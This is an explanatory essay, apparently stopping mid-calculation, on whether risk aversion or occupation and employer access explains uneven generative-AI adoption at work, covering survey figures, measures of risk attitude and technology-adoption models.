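# Risk attitudes, occupation and access: who adopts AI at work, and what uneven adoption means for inequality

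## The argument that cautious workers will fall behind

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or audio on request, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot. Programmers, chief executives and financial advisers use it far more than cleaners, warehouse staff and practical nurses. Graduates use it more than people who stopped at high school, and men use it more often than women. A common explanation is that cautious people wait to adopt it, and a common worry is that they will lose pay and jobs as a result. Some researchers instead attribute the differences to the work people do and what their employers let them use, which would make caution a minor cause.

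### Where adoption stands

Adoption means any use of generative AI for one's job, however rare. By that measure, 45% of US workers were adopters in May 2026, according to *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026). The figure comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 American adults aged 18 to 64. Respondents read a short definition of generative AI, and those with a job then answer yes or no to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming) shows that the rate was 33% when the question was first asked in August 2024, fell to 31% that November, and then rose every quarter through May 2026.

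Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, where the same team posts its results, shows that the next round ended the run, with the figure falling nearly five points to 40.5% in August 2026. Recent rounds have included about 3,500 workers each, so chance alone would usually move the figure by only two or three points. The drop could reflect a real decline in adoption or a change in the kind of people who answered, and one round is not enough to tell which.

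Europe is some way behind the US. In January and February 2026, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, put the same yes-or-no question to roughly 3,000 workers in each of seven countries, the US and six in Europe. In the US 43% said yes, compared with 32% in Europe, where the share ranged from 36% in the UK to 26% in Italy.

### Why surveys disagree

Other surveys of American workers put AI use at work anywhere from 28% to 55%, and much of the difference comes from the questions they ask. Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, reported a Gallup finding that 28% of employees use AI at least weekly. *AI and Time at Work*, by Lazer, Uslu and colleagues at Northeastern University (2026), counted everyone who uses AI for work at least once a month and found 45%. That figure excludes a further 10% who had tried it only once or twice, so 55% had ever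 used it. The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) also found 55%, but with a definition broader than generative AI. It asked in March 2026 whether people had used AI on the job for any of 11 tasks, and its examples of AI included machine learning and voice recognition. Three in ten of these users had not used AI in the previous week, so about 39% of all workers had, and about 13% had used it every day.

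The Northeastern figure and the Real-Time Population Survey's May 2026 figure are both 45%, but the match is a coincidence because the first counts monthly users of AI and the second counts anyone who says they use generative AI.

Question wording does not explain every difference between surveys. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a separate tracker of people who work for organizations, found that 32% used AI "a few times a week or more" in August 2026, including 16% who used it daily, and that 53% used it at least a few times a year. The 32% is higher than the 28% in Gallup's other study, even though its stricter definition of use should have made it lower. The other study took two years, and its older answers may explain its lower figure.

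Surveys of firms find even lower adoption. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts adoption at about 18% of US firms at the end of 2025, compared with about 41% of workers that November. Workers can use ChatGPT even if their firm hasn't adopted AI. The Census Bureau's question to firms was also narrow, asking until November 2025 only whether they used AI in producing goods or services. European statisticians ask about other purposes too, and Bick and colleagues found in the European data that five times as many firms used AI for any business purpose as used it for production.

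### Who uses it

However surveys ask about it, AI use rises with education and pay and is higher in desk jobs. The comparisons below by pay and type of job come from Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026), a survey of 1,533 people in the US workforce that the polling firm Ipsos ran in June. The occupation figures pool four rounds of the Real-Time Population Survey, from August 2025 to May 2026.

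| Comparison | Measure | Higher group | Lower group | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | AI for work at least monthly | Graduate degree: 74% | High school graduates: 30% | Lazer and colleagues |
| Education and pay | AI at work at least occasionally | College graduates: 80% | Under $50,000 and no degree: about 50% | Groundwork Collaborative |
| Type of job | AI at work at least monthly | White-collar: 54% | Blue-collar: 21% | Groundwork Collaborative |
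| Industry | AI daily | Technology: 44% | Lowest industry: 8% | Gallup |
| Occupation | Generative AI for the job at all | Computer and information research scientists: 87% | Animal caretakers: 5% | Bick and colleagues |
| Age, among AI users | Every day last week | 18 to 49: 26% | 50 and over: 20% | Census Bureau |
| Sex, among AI users | Every day last week | Men: 30% | Women: 17% | Census Bureau |

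The widest gap is between occupations. But the rows overlap, because graduates are also more likely to have desk jobs, higher salaries and employers in technology or finance, so the table cannot show which of these factors matters. The gap between men and women depends on the measure. Among people who had ever used AI at work, nearly equal shares of men (29%) and women (32%) had not used it in the previous week, but men were far more likely to have used it every day.

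### The argument in four premises

Fortune (2026) raised the worry about falling behind in a report on the gender gap in AI use and the prospect of a two-tier economy. The report featured First Prompt, a lab that advises businesses on preventing inequitable adoption. *Women Worry, Men Adopt* (2026) argues more carefully that groups more attentive to AI's social and ethical harms may use it less, and may then miss out on gains in productivity, learning and careers. It treats the gap as partly a governance problem, since unsafe or opaque systems put off the people most sensitive to harm, and does not advise women to worry less.

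Set out in full, the argument that cautious workers will fall behind has four premises:

1. Groups of workers differ in risk attitude, which is how willing a person is to accept a gamble with known odds.
2. Risk attitude decides who adopts AI.
3. Early adopters gain something that late adopters cannot soon recover, such as skill, reputation or a better job.
4. The gain is large enough to widen gaps in pay and employment.

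The first half of the argument is that cautious workers use AI less, and a study in the journal *PNAS Nexus* shows how people support it. Researchers surveyed around 3,000 Canadians and Americans and asked them to choose between a sure $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000. Both options are worth $1,000 on average, so the choice reflects a person's attitude to risk. Euronews (2026) reported that women took the sure sum more often than men and were about 11% more likely to say that AI's risks outweigh its benefits. In Caltech's *New study examines gender differences in perceptions of artificial intelligence risk*, co-author Beatrice Magistro calls risk "a key part of the puzzle" of why women are more skeptical of AI. These findings concern opinions about AI, and the argument also requires that those opinions affect whether people use it.

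The argument also confuses risk attitude with perceived risk, which is what a person believes about how likely and how bad AI's harms are. A keen gambler may still think AI is dangerous. *Women Worry, Men Adopt* is about perceived risk, whereas the choice between $1,000 and a coin toss concerns risk attitude.

Whether cautious workers fall behind depends on the size of each step in the argument as well as its direction, as some invented numbers show. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another are cautious, and that 40% of cautious people adopt AI against 50% of everyone else. Adoption is then 44% in the more cautious group and 46% in the other, a gap of two points. If using AI raises pay by 5%, average pay in the two groups moves apart by 0.1%. If instead no cautious person adopts and everyone else does, the adoption gap becomes 20 points and the pay gap 1%. In either case, the pay gap closes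 if the more cautious group catches up a year later and earns the same premium from then on.

### The rival account

The competing explanation is that occupation and access decide who adopts AI, and that caution matters little or is a by-product of them. A worker has access if they are allowed, equipped, trained and encouraged to use AI, and can afford it.

Part of the case comes from the gap in workplace AI use between the US and Europe. Bick and colleagues used a statistical method called an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition to estimate how much of the gap reflects differences between the workforces in age, education, occupation, industry and firm size. These differences account for 55% of the average gap, with occupation, industry and firm size counting for more than demographics. When the economists added whether employers encourage workers to use AI, they could account for nearly all of it.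 This does not prove cause, since a firm may encourage AI because its staff already use it.

Evidence on individual workers points the same way. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) cites Humlum and Vestergaard's research on Danish workers, which found that employer encouragement substantially raises both adoption and the amount of use. Non-adopters most often named a need for training as a barrier, and employers' restrictions were another leading one. The same paper notes that the workplace may matter less because the tools are cheap and fairly easy to use, so workers can get them without their employer's help.

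Caution could also result from a person's position at work. In the Northeastern survey, 22% of workers with limited experience who mostly follow instructions expected AI to have only a negative effect on their job, compared with 9% of those who set strategy. Among monthly AI users, 51% said AI was making people in their line of work more productive, compared with 10% of other workers. Perhaps using AI makes people hopeful about it, or perhaps hopeful people try it first. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, adds that AI users are more likely to hold good jobs already, so a simple comparison with non-users would attribute to AI advantages that users had before they adopted it.

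Both accounts fit into a small model from Bick and colleagues. A worker uses AI for a task when the gain in productivity, g, is greater than the cost of adopting it, χ. The cost has three parts:

χ = μ + ξ + ε

Here μ is a barrier that comes with the task, such as confidential data that managers do not want in a chatbot. The term ξ covers the worker's skills, beliefs, preferences and earlier experience with AI, and ε is whatever else makes AI easy or hard for that worker on that task. The argument about caution emphasizes the preferences in ξ, while the rival account emphasizes g and μ, which come with the job. An employer's ban is hard to classify because, if it covers everything a worker does, it makes AI harder for that worker to use on every task. In the data, it then looks like a cautious temperament unless someone has asked about the employer's rules.

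The remedies under the rival account are training, encouragement and access, but *Women Worry, Men Adopt* argues that closing the gender gap takes more than these.

### Measures and comparisons

Adoption doesn't measure intensity of use, meaning how often and for how many tasks a worker uses AI. Between November 2024 and May 2026, adoption in the US rose from 31% to 45%, but Bick and colleagues found that the average user's weekly hours with AI at work stayed flat. A group that starts late can therefore catch up in adoption and still use AI less intensively.

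Exposure is a prediction of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it. In one widely used version, Eloundou and colleagues judged whether a language model could at least double a worker's productivity on each task. An occupation's score is the share of its tasks for which the model could.

Researchers measure how well an exposure score predicts adoption by the share of variation it explains, or R². This is the percentage of the differences between people, or between occupations, that a set of facts accounts for. Exposure scores explain between 5% and 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations, depending on the score.

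Occupation can explain a modest share of the variation in AI use even when adoption rates differ greatly between occupations. Suppose an economy is split equally between software workers, 80% of whom use AI, and care workers, 20% of whom do. Software workers are four times as likely to use AI, yet occupation explains only 36% of the variation between individuals, because some software workers don't use AI and some care workers do. A figure for variation across occupations is therefore not comparable with one for variation across workers. The first is based on occupational averages, which hide the differences between people in the same job.

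Researchers compare workers within the same occupation because men and women can differ in overall AI use simply by holding different jobs. A second imaginary economy has the same two occupations as the first, with the same rate of AI use in each. Half of the men and a quarter of the women work in software, and the rest work in care. As a result, 50% of men and 35% of women use AI, a gap of 15 points, although men and women in the same job use it at identical rates. Comparing workers within each occupation removes the part of the gap that comes from who holds which job. Four in five detailed US occupations have adoption rates above 20%, and only one in six is above 70%, so most have enough users and non-users to compare.

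Comparing workers within the same occupation can overstate or understate the effect of caution. People with the same job title may do different tasks, so a gap that seems to reflect temperament may come from the work. And if cautious people choose different occupations in the first place, comparing only within occupations leaves out part of that effect.

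## What a risk attitude is and how well it can be measured

The argument that cautious workers will fall behind assumes that groups of workers differ in risk attitude. To check this, we need to define risk attitude precisely enough to measure it, and the measure must give similar results when repeated. Economists have a good definition, but their measures often give conflicting results.

### The certainty equivalent

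A single choice between a sure $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000, like the one in the *PNAS Nexus* survey, only sorts people into two groups. A finer measure is the certainty equivalent, the sure sum that a person values as much as the gamble. Someone who would take $701 instead of the gamble but would turn down $699 has a certainty equivalent of about $700. The gamble pays $1,000 on average, so this person gives up about $300 to avoid the risk, a difference economists call the risk premium. A person is risk averse if the certainty equivalent is below the gamble's average payoff, risk neutral if the two are equal, and risk seeking if it is above.

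To compare people who faced gambles of different sizes, economists assume a formula for utility, meaning how much a person values an amount of money x. The most common is constant relative risk aversion:

u(x) = x^(1 − r) / (1 − r)

The number r is the person's degree of risk aversion. (When r is 1, the natural logarithm of x replaces the formula.) If r is 0, each extra dollar is worth as much as the one before, and the person is risk neutral. If r is positive, each extra dollar is worth less than the last, so winning $2,000 is less than twice as good as winning $1,000. For a person with r = 0.5, the utility of $2,000 is about 89.4, and a 50% chance of it is worth half that, 44.7. A sure $500 also has a utility of 44.7, so $500 is the certainty equivalent of the gamble. Relative risk aversion is constant in that the person feels the same about staking a tenth of their money whether they are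 rich or poor.

The value of r depends on what counts as x. If the same person thinks of the gamble as an addition to $50,000 of savings, r = 0.5 gives a certainty equivalent of $995, which is almost risk neutral. Estimates from different experiments are therefore hard to compare. Chavez, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Relating Cognitive Skills and Personality Traits to Economic Preferences*, list earlier estimates from 0.28 for a small group of American adults to 1.32 for Ugandan farmers, and warn that the studies used different formulas and stakes.

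### Other reasons to avoid a gamble

Risk attitude concerns gambles with known odds, while ambiguity aversion is a dislike of unknown odds. The economist Daniel Ellsberg illustrated ambiguity aversion in 1961 with two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn whether a red or a black ball wins $100. No belief about the second urn can justify both preferences, because if it has fewer than 50 red balls, it must have more than 50 black ones.

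Loss aversion means that a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. A loss-averse person may refuse an even bet to win $110 or lose $100, yet prefer a 50% chance of $210 to a sure $100, even though the second choice only adds $100 to every outcome of the first. Tanaka and Munro, in a study listed by Chavez and colleagues, estimated that Ugandan farmers weighed losses almost four times as heavily as gains. They estimated the farmers' r separately, from lotteries in which nobody could lose.

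*Is it All Connected?*, a laboratory study of 11 patterns in people's choices, treats risk aversion over small stakes, loss aversion and ambiguity aversion as separate phenomena. One group can be more risk-averse than another but less ambiguity-averse. In a study of only 32 American teenagers and 31 adults, Tymula and colleagues found that the teenagers were more averse to known risks than the adults were, and attributed teenage recklessness to a tolerance for ambiguity.

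Perceived risk is also distinct, because it is a belief that evidence can change. Suppose two bookkeepers, Dana and Omar, can use an AI tool that saves $40 worth of time when it works and costs $200 to put right when it makes a mistake. Dana believes it fails one time in ten, so she expects to gain $16 per use on average, but she will not risk losing $200. Omar does not mind risk, but he believes it fails one time in four, so he expects to lose $20 per use on average. A survey would record both as people who do not use AI. Good evidence that the tool fails one time in ten would persuade Omar to use it but not Dana, who already believes that. If Dana had instead refused because nobody could tell her the failure rate, she would be ambiguity averse, and the evidence might persuade her too.

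### Lottery tasks and the general risk question

Researchers measure risk attitude either by watching people choose between gambles or by asking them about themselves. Charles Holt and Susan Laury published the most popular lottery task in 2002. A participant sees ten rows and chooses option A or B in each. In the low-stakes version, A pays either $2.00 or $1.60, and B pays either $3.85 or $0.10. For both options, the chance of the higher sum rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. A risk-neutral person picks A in the first four rows and B from the fifth row on. Someone who stays with A for one more row has a coefficient of relative risk aversion (r) between about 0.15 and 0.41. The experimenter then draws one row at random and plays the participant's chosen gamble for real money, which gives people a reason to answer honestly.

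*Gender differences in risk attitudes*, by Antonio Filippin in IZA World of Labor, describes three simpler tasks. In the Eckel and Grossman task, people pick one of five lotteries, and the average payout rises from €4 to €6 as the risk rises. In the investment game, they divide €4 between a safe account and an investment that has an even chance of paying two and a half times the stake or nothing. In the bomb task, they choose how many of 100 boxes to collect and earn ten cents for each, but lose everything if one of the boxes they collected contains the bomb. A risk-neutral person collects 50.

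Researchers can instead ask people how willing they are to take risks in general, on a scale from 0 to 10. Germany's main household survey, the Socio-Economic Panel, popularized this question. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues validated it in 2011 by showing that people who rated themselves as more willing to take risks also took more risk in a lottery for real money. The question takes a few seconds and needs no prize money, so large surveys can include it easily.

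### How far the measures agree

In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) pooled 358 measures from surveys that followed 579,114 people over time. They sorted the measures into self-ratings, counts of risky activities such as drinking, and behavioral tasks such as lotteries. They estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error, at 0.61 for self-ratings, 0.60 for activity counts and only 0.25 for behavioral tasks. A single lottery task is therefore a poor guide to how the same person will choose next time.

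The measures also agree poorly with one another. The average correlation between any two was 0.17, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Self-ratings correlated with each other at 0.41 on average and behavioral tasks at 0.20, but measures of different types correlated at about 0.1 or less. A person's caution in a lottery task therefore barely predicts whether that person claims to be cautious.

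Part of the problem may lie in the lottery tasks. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 39 measures of risk preference to 1,507 adults. They found a general factor, a single underlying tendency to take risks, which emerged from people's self-ratings and extended to the risky behaviour they reported. Choices between lotteries had a separate factor. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used to Capture Individual Differences*, which reused the data, reports that the general factor accounted for 61% of the variation the statistical model explained. Scores on the general factor correlated at 0.85 over six months in a subgroup of 109 people.

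In a companion paper from the same year, Pedroni and colleagues compared six behavioral tasks in the same group of people. People who ranked as cautious on one task often did not on another, partly because they used different strategies for different tasks.

In *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, Schneider and Sutter (2026) offer another explanation, that risk attitude has several parts and the usual lottery tasks measure only one. They tested 658 German pupils, nearly all aged 10 to 18. Each pupil first chose between a sure 70 units of experimental money and an even chance of 140 or nothing. The computer lowered the sure sum after a safe choice and raised it after a risky one, and three rounds gave an approximate certainty equivalent. They used six lotteries of this kind to trace each pupil's utility curve without assuming constant relative risk aversion.

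Schneider and Sutter calculated risk aversion and two other traits from the curve. Prudence is a preference for facing an unavoidable risk when one is well off instead of badly off. Temperance is a preference for spreading out separate risks instead of facing them all at once. The researchers compared these traits with 11 indices of what the pupils said they did or wanted, from saving pocket money to compulsive smartphone use. A simple lottery measure of risk aversion was related to only four of the 11, and the general risk question to six, though some of these links were weak. Prudence was linked to healthier habits, but risk aversion was not.

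The general question did better, they argue, because people's answers reflect prudence and temperance as well as risk aversion. But the lottery measure did better on their one index about work. Pupils it classed as risk-averse were less keen on competitive pay and insecure careers, while answers to the general question were not clearly related to this preference. No single measure was best for every kind of behavior, so results based on one measure may not hold for another.

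### Women and men

The best-known group difference is that women are, on average, more risk averse than men. In Schneider and Sutter's study, girls were about 0.26 standard deviations more risk averse than boys, which is a small gap compared with how widely individuals vary. According to IZA World of Labor, the usual finding is that a randomly chosen woman has about a 60% chance of being more risk averse than a randomly chosen man. If the sexes were identical, the chance would be 50%. Gender accounts for only 3% to 4% of the variation in risk aversion.

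If risk attitudes follow a bell curve with the same spread for both sexes, a 60% chance corresponds to a gap of about 0.36 standard deviations, and the two curves overlap by about 86%. If "cautious" means being in the more risk-averse half of the population, about 57% of women and 43% of men are cautious. The invented example of how caution might affect adoption assumed a larger difference, 60% and 40%, and still produced an adoption gap of only two points.

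Some economists think that even this overstates the difference. Julie Nelson reanalyzed the results of the investment game and found a detectable difference in averages but a lot of overlap between men and women. Filippin and Paolo Crosetto collected data from 54 published papers that had used Holt and Laury's task on about 7,000 people in all. Fewer than 10% of the papers showed a gender difference. The average gap was about a third of that found with the investment game or the Eckel and Grossman task. The bomb task, which Crosetto and Filippin invented, showed no gap.

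The count of papers is weaker evidence than the average gap. The papers averaged about 130 participants, too few to detect a small difference reliably, so many would have found nothing even if a small gap existed. The gap may depend on whether a task includes an option with no risk, which women may choose more often than men. The investment game and the Eckel and Grossman task include such an option, but the Holt and Laury and bomb tasks do not. The choice in the *PNAS Nexus* study also included one, so a gender gap is most likely to appear on that kind of question.

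The size of the gamble may matter too. Chavez and colleagues, among them the Nobel laureate James Heckman, gave lotteries to 2,204 fifth-graders in Sichuan, China, with prizes of between 2 and 200 tokens. Their main concern was that children make mistakes. They modeled the chance that a child chooses option B over option A as:

P(B) = (1 − g) × Φ((U_B − U_A) / σ) + g / 2

Here g is the chance that the child guesses, and U_A and U_B are the utilities of the two options. The noise term σ measures how erratically the child compares them, and the function Φ turns the result into a probability. When σ is very large, even a child with strong preferences chooses almost at random.

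A standard model, which assumed no guessing and unrelated errors from one choice to the next, gave the usual result that girls were more risk-averse, with an r of 0.946 compared with 0.845 for boys. The boys' choices were also noisier. When the model allowed for guessing and for some children being consistently more error-prone, and controlled for IQ and personality, both sexes had an r of 0.970. Some of the original gap therefore came from differences in how consistently the children chose rather than in how much risk they wanted.

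They then replaced constant relative risk aversion with a formula in which risk aversion can change with the stakes:

relative risk aversion = r + β × (x + w)^(1 − r)

The payoff is x, and w is the money a person starts with, which the economists set at 1. If β is positive and r is below 1, risk aversion grows with the payoff. This formula fitted the choices better, especially the girls'. At a payoff of zero, boys had a risk aversion of 0.862 and girls 0.669, and the 2025 version of the paper concluded that boys were considerably more risk averse. But its estimates imply that girls' risk aversion rises faster with the payoff. Boys and girls are equally risk averse at about 30 tokens, and at 200 tokens girls' risk aversion is about 1.46 and boys' is 1.08.

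*Relating Cognitive Skills and Personality Traits to Economic Preferences* (Chavez Padilla, Feng and colleagues, revised version, 2026) concludes that girls are less risk averse than boys for small gambles and more risk averse for larger ones. In Holt and Laury's original experiment, by contrast, women were more risk averse than men at ordinary stakes but not when the payoffs were 20 times higher.

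Results for ten-year-olds may not apply to workers. Andreoni, Di Girolamo and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Preferences of Children and Adolescents in Relation to Gender, Cognitive Skills*, tested more than 1,400 children aged 3 to 15 and found that girls were more risk averse than boys in adolescence but not before it. The evidence on adults supports a small average difference between women and men, and its size depends heavily on the task. According to IZA World of Labor, the few studies that test whether risk attitudes explain gender gaps in the labor market found a negligible effect, although risk attitudes may explain much of why fewer women start businesses.

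### Age, income and country

Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries and found that preferences, including risk attitude, differ more within countries than between them. Becker, Borner and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Variation in Risk and Time Preferences*, combined this survey with others to cover 116 countries. According to a summary of their results, 190researchblog's *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, women are more risk averse than men in most countries, and willingness to take risks usually falls with age and rises with personal income.

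These patterns match those in AI use, which is also higher among better-paid people. But the income pattern does not show whether higher income makes people more willing to take risks or whether taking risks raises their income. Between countries the pattern reverses, with average willingness to take risks often lower in richer ones. A preference for risk therefore probably does not explain why AI use is higher in rich countries than in poor ones.

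Differences by education are harder to establish. Schneider and Sutter found that pupils with higher cognitive ability were less risk averse. Andersson and colleagues, cited by Chavez and colleagues, found that this relationship arises partly because people who do well on cognitive tests make fewer mistakes in lottery tasks. Among the Chinese children, family background had little direct influence on risk attitude once the economists accounted for IQ and personality.

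### How measurement error hides a link

Poor measures make real relationships look weaker than they are. If the errors in two measures are random and unrelated to each other, then:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose the true correlation between risk attitude and AI use is 0.30, and a survey measures risk attitude with a reliability of 0.5 and AI use with a reliability of 0.8. The observed correlation would be 0.30 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.19. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation explained, so risk attitude would seem to explain 3.6% of the variation in AI use when it explains 9%.

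The table shows the same calculation with the reliabilities from Bagaïni and colleagues, again assuming a true correlation of 0.30 and a reliability of 0.8 for AI use.

| Measure of risk attitude | Reliability | Observed correlation | Variation it seems to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | 0.61 | 0.21 | 4.4% |
| Survey in the example | 0.50 | 0.19 | 3.6% |
| Behavioral task | 0.25 | 0.13 | 1.8% |

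A study needs about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30, but about 430 to detect one of 0.13. So if a small study using a lottery task finds no link with AI use, a link may still exist.

Random error does not explain every weak result, though. If self-ratings and behavioral tasks measured exactly the same trait, their reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.25 would still allow a correlation of about 0.39. The observed correlation is about 0.1 or less, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.26 at most after correcting for random error. Bagaïni and colleagues likewise found that reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed. The two types of measure seem to capture largely different things, so correcting for random error does not help a researcher who has used the wrong one.

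Errors can also make a link look stronger than it is. If people who exaggerate their boldness in a survey also exaggerate how much they use AI, the two answers will be correlated even if risk attitude has no effect on AI use.

Comparing workers within the same occupation makes random error a bigger problem, because it removes any real differences in risk attitude between occupations but leaves all of the error. Suppose a measure has a reliability of 0.50 and occupation accounts for 10% of the variance in scores. Within an occupation, the measure's reliability falls to 0.44. Surveys also usually record occupation much more accurately than risk attitude, so a statistical model that includes both will tend to attribute some of the effect of caution to occupation.

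## Whether a cautious worker should wait

Whether cautious workers adopt AI late depends on whether waiting is the safer choice and whether the difference in risk is big enough to change a decision, so even a perfect measure of risk attitude would not settle the question. Three invented cases test this. In each, a worker who earns $50,000 a year decides whether to put time and money into an AI tool. The cases compare a risk-neutral worker with one whose relative risk aversion, the r in the utility formula, is 2. *Risk Aversion, Information Acquisition, and Technology Adoption* (Smith and Ulu, 2017), a mathematical study of decisions about technologies of uncertain value, gives 2 to 10 as a typical range, so an r of 2 is cautious but far from extreme.

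In these cases x is the worker's income for the year, including any gain or loss. When r is 2, utility is −1/x, and the certainty equivalent of a gamble is 1 divided by the average of 1/x.

### A cheap trial

Suppose the tool has an even chance of working out. If it does, the worker gains $3,000 over the year, and if it does not, the worker loses $2,000 in wasted time and fees. The average gain is $500, so a risk-neutral worker tries it. A worker with an r of 2 ends the year with either $53,000 or $48,000, which has a certainty equivalent of:

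1 / (0.5/53,000 + 0.5/48,000) ≈ $50,376

Risk aversion lowers the trial's value to this worker by $124, to about $376, so the worker still tries the tool. Only a worker with r above about 8.3 would refuse.

A worker with an r of 8.3 would also turn down an even chance of losing $4,600 or winning a billion dollars. Rabin (2000) proved in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* that, under expected-utility theory, even slight risk aversion over modest stakes implies an absurd degree of it over large ones. In expected-utility theory, people choose by averaging the utility of the possible outcomes, and they dislike risk only because each extra dollar is worth less than the last. For someone to refuse a good gamble over a few thousand dollars, the value of extra dollars has to fall so fast that a fortune adds almost nothing.

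Economists dispute how widely the proof applies. Schechter (2006) reports Cox and Sadiraj's reply that the problem arises when people add a gamble's payoff to their wealth before judging it, but not when they judge the payoff by itself. However, *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* extends similar arguments to many of the theories economists have proposed as replacements for expected utility theory.

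Rabin suspected that people refuse small gambles because of loss aversion. A worker who weighs losses more than 1.5 times as heavily as gains will refuse the trial, since 1.5 times the possible $2,000 loss equals the possible $3,000 gain. But workers can usually try an AI tool on one task at a time, which weakens the effect. If the worker replaces the single trial with ten independent small ones, each with an even chance of gaining $300 or losing $200, the average gain is still $500, but the chance of an overall loss falls from 50% to 17%. A worker who judges the ten trials by their total result would refuse them only if they weighed losses more than five times as heavily as gains.

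### The value of waiting

Now suppose that learning the tool takes $2,000 worth of time, which the worker cannot get back. There is a 35% chance that the tool works, in which case it yields $3,000 a year for two years before something better replaces it. A worker who waits a year will find out from colleagues, at no cost, whether it works, but will have only one year of gains left. The average values are:

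Adopt now: 0.35 × $6,000 − $2,000 = $100

Wait a year: 0.35 × ($3,000 − $2,000) = $350

Waiting gives up the first year's gains, which average $1,050. It also saves $2,000 in the 65% of cases where the tool turns out not to work, an average saving of $1,300. Even a risk-neutral worker should therefore wait, although adopting now would be profitable on average.

The $250 difference is an option value, the benefit of being able to decide later. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, illustrates it with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, and from next year it will sell for either $150 or $50, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300 on average, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. This result does not depend on risk aversion, and Pindyck adds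 that the firm should wait even if it could hedge the price risk with widget futures. He and Avinash Dixit later developed the theory in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994).

Waiting has an option value only if the investment is irreversible and the firm can postpone it. The firm should wait only if that value exceeds the income it would lose in the meantime. In Pindyck's example, it should build at once if the factory costs less than $642. Similarly, the worker would do better to start now if learning the AI tool cost less than about $1,600.

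Risk attitude shifts the decision only a little unless it is extreme. With a learning cost of $2,000, a risk-neutral worker should start now if the chance that the tool works is above 40%. The threshold rises to 43% for a worker with an r of 2 and to 57% for one with an r of 10. Moderate caution therefore changes the decision only for workers who put the chance between 40% and 43%. Beliefs about the tool matter more, since a worker who puts the chance at 35% waits and one who puts it at 50% starts, whether they are risk neutral or have an r of 2.

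### Learning before adopting

Those beliefs change as reports come in. Suppose a worker starts with a probability g that a tool works. Colleagues' reports are favorable with probability a if it does work and with probability b if it does not. After n reports, k of them favorable, the worker's estimate becomes:

p = g·a^k·(1 − a)^(n − k) / [g·a^k·(1 − a)^(n − k) + (1 − g)·b^k·(1 − b)^(n − k)]

If g is 35%, a is 70% and b is 40%, one favorable report raises the estimate to about 49% and one unfavorable report lowers it to about 21%.

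Jensen (1982), in *Adoption and diffusion of an innovation of uncertain profitability*, built a model of adoption on this kind of updating. Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, explains that a firm in Jensen's model waits to adopt until its estimate reaches a cutoff. Because the reports are free and the estimate approaches the truth over time, the firm eventually adopts any profitable technology. It may also adopt an unprofitable one after a run of misleading reports. Two firms with the same attitude to risk can adopt years apart if their starting estimates differ, and such differences can produce the S-shaped curve that adoption often follows.

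Information often costs money, and McCardle (1985), in *Information Acquisition and the Adoption of New Technology*, added this cost to the problem, which gives the firm two cutoffs. The firm adopts the technology if its estimate of profitability rises above the upper cutoff, rejects it if the estimate falls below the lower one, and keeps paying for information in between. Even a manager who follows this rule will sometimes reject a profitable technology.

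Hoppe also describes reasons to wait that do not depend on a dislike of risk. Balcer and Lippman showed that news of a coming improvement can lead a firm to put off adopting the current version. This could matter for generative AI, whose developers release new models every few months. In a model by Mariotti, the first firm to adopt reveals the technology's quality to all the others, so each firm would like another to go first. As a result, it is possible that no firm ever adopts.

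Caution still has an effect in these models. According to Hoppe, Chatterjee and Eliashberg found that less risk-averse firms can expect to adopt earlier. Smith and Ulu studied a person who can adopt a technology, reject it or pay for another report. They proved that a more risk-averse person never rejects it later than a less risk-averse one, because rejection has a certain outcome and the other two choices are gambles. In one of their examples, a risk-neutral person rejects the technology after six reports, four of them bad, while a person with an r of 6 rejects it after a single bad report.

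No such rule covers the choice between adopting now and paying for more information. Smith and Ulu give the example of a person with about $23 and a technology that has an 8% chance of losing $20, a 35% chance of losing $10.55 and a 57% chance of gaining $25. A report costs $3. The more risk-averse of two people adopts at once, and the slightly less risk-averse one buys the report. Someone who adopts after buying the report is less likely to lose $20, but if they do, they have a fifth of a cent left instead of $3. The more risk-averse person skips the report to avoid that outcome.

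Smith and Ulu conclude that no reasonable limit on risk aversion rules out such reversals. Information makes a bad outcome less likely, but its cost makes that outcome worse, which can deter even a moderately cautious person from gathering it. However, Smith and Ulu prove that a person whose attitude to a given gamble does not change with wealth adopts no earlier than a risk-neutral person. Workers can learn about a chatbot cheaply, from colleagues or a free version, so the cost of information adds little to any loss. Caution should therefore usually delay adoption here, as the argument about cautious workers assumes.

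### Learning AI as insurance

The argument also assumes that doing without AI is the safe choice. Suppose instead that a worker without AI skills has an 8% chance of losing their job, and with it $20,000 of income. Spending $2,000 on learning AI removes this danger. The expected loss is only $1,600, so a risk-neutral worker does not bother. For a worker with an r of 2, the certainty equivalent of not learning is:

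1 / (0.92/50,000 + 0.08/30,000) ≈ $47,470

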